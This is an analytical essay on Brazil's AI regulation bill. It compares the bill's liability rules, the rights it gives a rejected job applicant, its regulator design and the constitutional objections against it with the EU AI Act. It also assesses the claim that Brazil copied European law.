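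Kira discusses the case of a professional announcer who sued a shopping centre's retailers' association, claiming that an advertisement made with Microsoft's Azure software used his voice without permission. The first court dismissed the claim, but in October 2024 a São Paulo appeal court annulled the judgment and ordered an expert comparison of the voices. The announcer could hardly have proved on his own that the software's training data included his voice. Reversing the burden of proof would help him, although an association that merely used the software may know little more about the training data than he does.

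Consumers lose little from the Senate's change. People harmed by a private company that sold them nothing, such as job applicants and employees, are the most exposed, because the 2023 text would have made the company strictly liable to them. Even that version limited each company's strict liability to its share of the damage, so a victim might have had to pursue several companies. Idec (2024), a consumer organisation, wanted strict and joint liability for every AI system, which would let a victim claim the full amount from any one of the companies responsible.

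The EU AI Act has no compensation rules. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove that a company's fault caused the damage, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product and doesn't require proof of fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and the link between them, though courts can presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

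That is close to what Article 37 would do in Brazil. The Brazilian bill covers more kinds of harm, since the directive compensates death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not discrimination as such. Still, a chapter that mostly refers to other laws is much weaker evidence of a distinctive Brazilian approach than the chapter Mendes and Kira examined.

### The industry objection

Companies object to the cost of the rights and to their overlap with existing law. FIEMG's *Privacidade em Pauta* (2025), a study from the industry federation of Minas Gerais state, argues that human review of every automated decision could be expensive and complex. It uses this to justify limiting the right to high-risk systems, which the Senate text already does. Companies would have to review only decisions that people challenge, and Article 7 lets the regulator create a simpler explanation procedure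 with small firms and startups in mind.

FIEMG points out that Article 20 of the LGPD already provides for review, but the overlap is only partial because the LGPD doesn't guarantee a human reviewer. The objection that the bill duplicates existing law is much stronger against the liability chapter. In its study, FIEMG argues that the Civil Code and the Consumer Protection Code may be enough, and that a parallel regime could cause legal uncertainty. Mulholland agrees that the Senate text largely repeats existing law, but sees this as a reason to write specific rules. FIEMG also raises compulsory insurance, which deserves more attention than it has had, because a right to compensation is worth little if the startup that owes it has no money.

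### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a woman applies for a job at a private company. Software from another firm ranks her below the cut-off, and she receives a standard rejection. Both the Senate text and the EU Act classify AI used in recruitment as high-risk.

A job applicant whose CV is ranked by software first has to find out that the software was used. The Senate text entitles her to information about her "interactions" with AI, but it is unclear whether sending a CV that software later ranks counts as one. The 2023 text protected her more clearly because it expressly covered automated decisions as well as interactions. Article 9 of the Senate text requires companies to explain how people can exercise their rights, which may alert her. In the EU, Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires the employer to tell her that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist a decision about her.

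A rejected job applicant might ask why she was unsuccessful. ITS Rio reads the Brazilian bill as requiring the developer, the distributor and the company using the system to explain the decision. She could therefore ask the software firm as well as the employer, though the rights chapter doesn't specify who must answer first. Either might withhold details as trade secrets. In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act gives her a claim only against the employer.

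In Brazil, the applicant could then contest the ranking and request human review. If a recruiter had already approved the list, the employer might argue that this approval counted as the review, and the rights chapter has no rule on how independent a reviewer must be. In the EU, she could use Article 22 of the GDPR if no human had meaningfully considered her application. If a recruiter had, she would need to argue, by analogy with SCHUFA, that the ranking largely determined the outcome. Neither system automatically suspends the hiring, so the employer may hire someone else before she gets an answer.

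If the employer refuses, she could go to court or complain to the Brazilian authority, which would probably be the ANPD because recruitment has no obvious sector regulator. In the EU, she could sue in a national court, or complain to the market surveillance authority about a breach of the AI Act and to the data protection authority about a breach of the GDPR.

The applicant would find it harder to get compensation. In Brazil she would generally have to show fault, unless the judge treated the software's use as a risky activity or reversed the burden of proof under Article 37. She would also need to show what she lost, which is difficult if she might not have got the job anyway. In the EU, she could seek damages for a GDPR breach or rely on equality law, which requires the employer to disprove discrimination once she establishes facts that suggest it. The Product Liability Directive would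 not cover the lost job.

The EU's high-risk rules on recruitment were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. In Brazil, a job applicant's right to a review of an automated decision still comes from Article 20 of the LGPD, and the employer may use another computer program to carry out that review.

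## The regulator and the dispute over copying Europe

In their December 2023 article, Mendes and Kira mention administrative mechanisms for enforcing rights and object to Pontes's removal of governance measures, but they don't discuss which body should enforce the law or how strong that body should be. This omission matters for an argument about legal borrowing, because a country can copy rules much more easily than it can copy the institutions that apply them.

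### The Senate's design

The 2023 text required the executive to designate a single "competent authority" but did not name one. The ANPD soon put itself forward. In *Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)*, Machado, Anjos and colleagues (2023) found many points of contact between the bill and the LGPD, which the ANPD already enforced, and called the ANPD a key authority for AI regulation. The ANPD had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but many high-risk systems do rely on personal data.

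By December 2024 Gomes had replaced the single authority with the SIA, a national system in which the ANPD coordinates the existing sector regulators. Under Article 48 each sector regulator writes the specific rules for AI in its field, supervises companies and punishes breaches. The central bank would presumably oversee a bank's lending software, and the health regulator would oversee a diagnostic tool. The ANPD works with the other members to issue binding general rules on impact assessments, incident reports and the information companies must publish. Article 47 also makes it the "residual regulator", with full powers wherever no sector regulator exists. The ANPD can order audits of high-risk systems and accredit researchers to examine data.

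The Senate's reasons for giving up the single authority must partly be inferred. Article 45 says that the SIA should "value and reinforce" the powers of sector regulators, and there is a practical case for this, since a central bank knows more about credit models than a data protection authority does. There was also a political case, because the Chamber had already passed PL 21/2020, which left AI regulation entirely to sector bodies. The SIA sits about halfway between that approach and the jurists'. In his June report, *Parecer*, Gomes (2024) says that the federal audit court had meanwhile warned against excessive or premature regulation.

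Senators Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus opposed even the compromise. They wanted to delete the ANPD's residual powers, which they saw as an undue concentration of power. Gomes kept them, arguing that somebody had to cover activities without a regulator. He was surely right, as recruitment software shows.

The maximum fine under Article 50 of the Brazilian bill is R$50 million per infraction, roughly US$10 million, or 2% of the group's turnover in Brazil. The article is clumsily drafted, but its formula comes from the LGPD, where R$50 million is a ceiling on the 2%. The EU Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The higher figure applies, except for smaller firms. A company with worldwide sales of €10 billion could therefore face a €700 million fine in Europe and one of less than €10 million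 in Brazil for the same banned system. Brazilian regulators could also suspend the system, permanently if necessary, or forbid the use of particular databases, which a large company would probably fear more than the fine.

### How the EU divides the work

In the EU, authorities in each member state supervise most AI systems, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. A board of national representatives tries to keep the 27 countries consistent in how they apply the rules. Brazil does not need such a board. The ANPD would supervise most general-purpose models by default, because no sector regulator covers them, and Article 33 lets it approve codes of conduct for their developers.

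The EU also relies on sector regulators, though it has drawn some of the boundaries more carefully. Suppose a bank uses software to sort job applicants. Article 74 of the EU Act makes financial supervisors responsible for a bank's high-risk AI only where the system is directly connected with financial services, so recruitment falls to another authority. The Brazilian bill makes each regulator responsible for AI within its existing legal powers and expects the ANPD to settle overlaps through agreements. A rejected applicant and the regulators themselves might not know whether the central bank or the ANPD should handle a complaint.

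### The constitutional objection

A senator introduced the bill, but under Article 61 of Brazil's constitution, only the president may propose laws that create or abolish ministries and public bodies. The Supreme Federal Court has extended this rule to laws that change what executive bodies do. Brazilian lawyers call a breach a *vício de iniciativa* (defect of initiative), and the president's signature does not cure it.

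Congress wrote the ANPD into the LGPD in 2018, but President Michel Temer vetoed those articles on the grounds that the proposal should have come from the executive. He then created the ANPD by provisional measure that December. The Senate text could face a similar objection because it gives the ANPD new powers and sets up new councils. The 2023 text was less exposed on one point because it let the executive choose the authority. If a court accepted the objection, a company could argue that the ANPD had no power to fine it. People could still sue under the rest of the law, but public enforcement would be at risk.

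The executive sent Congress its own bill, PL 6237/2025, on 8 December 2025 (date from Digital Policy Alert, *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance*). Marques Junior (2025) reproduces the bill and the ministers' official reasons for it in *Indicação nº 121/2025*, a request for a legal opinion from the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers. The ministers write that a bill on how the executive will organise itself should come from the executive, but they do not mention a constitutional defect. CGI.br (2026), in a technical note on the companion bill, says the government acted to avoid one. Given Article 61 and what happened in 2018, CGI.br's explanation is very likely correct.

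The companion bill also changes who is in charge by putting a Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence at the top of the system. The council would consist of the heads of the ANPD and up to five ministries. It would approve strategic guidelines for regulation, which the ANPD and the sector regulators would implement, and could require them to consider updating the high-risk list. It would first have to consult the other members of the SIA, but their advice would not be binding. The ANPD, which had become a regulatory agency by then, would keep its general rule-making and residual powers. Pontes's rival text of 2023 had also included a national council to guide and supervise AI.

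The council has some merit, because AI policy includes industrial subsidies and help for displaced workers, which are matters for elected governments. But the government is also a large user of the systems the law would control, including facial recognition, and under this bill ministers would set the direction for the agency that supervises them. Article 70 of the EU Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers independently and impartially. On this point the Senate text is closer to the European model than the executive's version, and Brazil would do better to stay close to it.

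The two bills use the acronym CRIA for different bodies. In the Senate text, CRIA is a council for cooperation among regulators. Gomes refused to give business confederations three seats in the SIA because the system was supposed to coordinate public bodies. In the executive's bill, CRIA is an advisory committee that includes companies, civil society and people affected by AI. CGI.br welcomes the collaborative design of both bills and spends most of its note arguing for a place on the committee.

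PL 6237/2025 cannot replace the main bill. It refers repeatedly to duties "in this Law" but contains no general set of duties for companies and no scale of fines. Congress would have to pass the two together or merge them.

### Transplant or Brussels effect

The legal historian Alan Watson, who popularised the term "legal transplant" in the 1970s, counted a rule as a transplant even if it changed a good deal in the country that adopted it. The bill's risk tiers are a transplant in his sense, because the Commission had published the same basic structure in 2021, two years before the bill. Mendes and Kira seem to use the term more narrowly, for a rule copied without much thought for local conditions, and their denial is plausible only in that sense.

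The phrase "Brussels effect" is similarly ambiguous. Anu Bradford, the law professor who coined it, calls the effect de facto when companies apply EU rules everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than several, and de jure when other states copy the rules. In Bradford's account, states often copy them because companies that already pay to comply want their domestic competitors to pay too. That explanation doesn't fit Brazil well, because industry has mostly lobbied to weaken the bill, and drafting began before any company had to comply with the EU Act. But the bill is a fairly clear example if the phrase covers any legislature that uses an EU text as its model.

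The denial of copying also mixes up how closely the bill resembles the EU AI Act, whether Brazil chose it for its own reasons, and whether it suits Brazilian institutions. These are separate questions, since a country may deliberately choose a close copy or write an original law that its regulators cannot enforce.

The most systematic evidence on how closely the bill resembles the EU Act is ITS Rio's matrix of June 2025, which used the version of the bill then in the Chamber. Adapting a method from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, ITS Rio listed each duty and marked whether it falls on the developer, the distributor or the company using the system. In the Brazilian bill, 34 of the 68 duties fall on all three, while in the EU Act 41 of the 43 fall on the developer and only a few on all three. ITS Rio concludes that Brazil spreads duties across the supply chain while the EU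 assigns them to particular actors.

This supports Mendes and Kira, though the pattern may come from Brazilian consumer law, which already tends to hold the whole supply chain responsible. The size of the difference also depends on how the duties are counted. All 14 public-sector duties fall on all three actors, and without them the share of duties that fall on all three drops from half to 20 of 54, or 37%. ITS Rio also counts the preliminary assessment, which the Senate made optional, and treats several parts of the right to an explanation as separate duties. It calls the study preliminary and had to merge some of the EU's categories to make the comparison. The finding about who bears the duties is therefore more useful than the totals, which are a poor measure of how demanding each law is.

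According to Gomes, Brazil's commission of jurists heard 54 speakers at its public hearings, received 103 written submissions and held an international seminar with another 24 speakers. Its final report ran to more than 900 pages. This was hardly thoughtless copying, but it doesn't show that the jurists would have chosen risk tiers without seeing the European proposal.

Other Brazilian accounts agree with Mendes and Kira, but several come from people close to the drafting. Data Privacy Brasil (2024) distinguishes the Brazilian discussion from uncritical legal transplantation and even "colonization", and its co-founder Bruno Bioni sat on the commission. Mariana Valente also sat on the commission, and the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice interviewed her in May 2023 about what was specific to Brazil's approach. The center thought the Brazilian work might inspire more creative regulation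 elsewhere in the Global South, with more attention to rights and social conditions.

The Senate's later changes are perhaps better evidence of independence from the EU, though not the kind Mendes and Kira had in mind. Senators added payment for copyright holders, took credit scoring off the high-risk list and tied liability to Brazil's existing codes. The EU had not asked for any of these changes. A bill can become more Brazilian because domestic lobbies are strong, and some of these changes leave the people Mendes and Kira worry about with less protection.

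### The critics of borrowing

The denial that Brazil copied Europe is hardest to defend on whether the bill suits Brazilian institutions. The European model assumes that regulators have enough engineers, lawyers and money to check what companies tell them. The ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, began work only in 2020. Its first fine under the LGPD, in 2023, was R$14,400 against a small telemarketing company. It now also enforces Brazil's 2025 law on children's online safety. If it cannot keep up, companies will file impact assessments that nobody reads.

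The enforceable rights that Mendes and Kira emphasize partly answer this objection, because people and associations can go to court without waiting for the ANPD. The SIA also partly answers it by using the staff and expertise of established regulators. The ANPD has also shown that it can act against a large company. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI, and it lifted the order in August after Meta agreed to give users more information and an easier way to object. But enforcing one order under a familiar law is a much smaller task than supervising every unregulated use of AI, and courts are slow. The objection therefore still holds, and Congress could do more to address it by funding the ANPD than by changing the bill's wording.

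The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, objects to the cost. It is affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which receives funding from technology companies. In 2021 the think tank estimated that the EU Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. The Centre for European Policy Studies, which had helped produce the cost study behind the estimate, replied that the think tank had misread a worst-case figure and applied it far too widely. The general worry is still reasonable for Brazil, where a start-up may have less capital to spend on compliance than a European one, and the audit court has raised it as well as industry.

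The Senate took this objection seriously. Gomes cites economic freedom as the reason for relaxing the rules on assessments, and the bill lets regulators run sandboxes, supervised trials in which companies test products under lighter rules. Mendes and Kira would presumably reply that the harm from a bad system matters too, and that it falls on people who had no say in whether to use it. That is a good reason to regulate high-risk uses, but it doesn't settle how much documentation each one needs.

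Arguing from the other direction, Marco Almada and Anca Radu (2024) say in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that the EU Act relies on product-safety law to protect fundamental rights, although such law is poorly suited to the task, and that countries which follow the Act may import this weakness. A technical check is much better at establishing that a machine won't catch fire than at establishing that a decision about welfare benefits was fair.

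The Brazilian reply is strongest here, at least for the 2023 text, which treated the European structure as insufficient and added rights that did not depend on a system's risk tier. But the Senate later tied the main rights to the high-risk list, so a person harmed by a system not on that list faces the weakness Almada and Radu describe.

### Kira on borrowing in competition law

Kira's 2025 ProMarket article shows more fully what Kira considers good borrowing, though it concerns Brazil's digital competition bill, PL 4675/2025, rather than the AI bill. The article isn't a detached assessment, because the bill grew out of the Finance Ministry's work and Kira discloses having been a consultant to the ministry on competition in digital markets.

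Kira contrasts the bill with a 2022 proposal that closely followed the EU's Digital Markets Act. The newer bill came out of a study of more than ten jurisdictions and draws more on Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan. Brazil's competition authority, CADE, would decide which large companies need special obligations and tailor them to each company, whereas the European law applies a common set to every designated "gatekeeper". The bill amends the existing competition law and gives CADE a new digital markets unit, but CADE's tribunal would make the final decisions. Kira values this arrangement because CADE is already a capable institution. In the Google Shopping case, however, CADE took more than five years to reach a tied vote, which its president broke in Google's favour. The Chamber kept the basic arrangement when it passed the bill on 3 December 2026, according to Câmara dos Deputados'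 *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*.

Kira's standard is to compare many models and build on an authority that already works. Kira does not apply it to the AI bill, but the 2023 text falls short of that standard because it took its main structure from one foreign model and left the authority unnamed. The Senate text does better on the authority, since it relies on the ANPD and the sector regulators, though the ANPD is much younger than CADE. By this standard, the competition bill has a stronger claim to be Brazil's own than the AI bill that Mendes and Kira defended.

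### Following a model that is still changing

The EU has meanwhile begun to revise its own Act. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the main high-risk duties, including those on recruitment. The delay could last until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Its main reason was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late. Many member states had also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. The proposal would also give the AI Office more power over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

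Europe's delay weakens the case for Brazil to imitate the EU AI Act closely. Deputies do not yet have years of European enforcement of the high-risk rules to learn from, and companies that have put off complying in Europe have less reason to bring European practices to Brazil. Opponents of the bill can fairly ask why Brazil should hurry. But the delay concerns the timetable and the supporting standards, and the Commission did not propose to abandon risk tiers. Europe's difficulties also do nothing to help a Brazilian who is refused a job by software in 2027.

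The more useful lesson is that a legal duty can stall when it depends on rules that have yet to be written. The Brazilian bill leaves the regulators to settle the format of impact assessments, the time limits for explanations and much of the detail on high-risk uses. Under Article 42 of Gomes's text, companies need not report a serious incident until the sector regulator has set the deadline and defined what counts as serious. If the regulator never does so, the duty could remain without effect indefinitely, without Congress having to vote for a delay.
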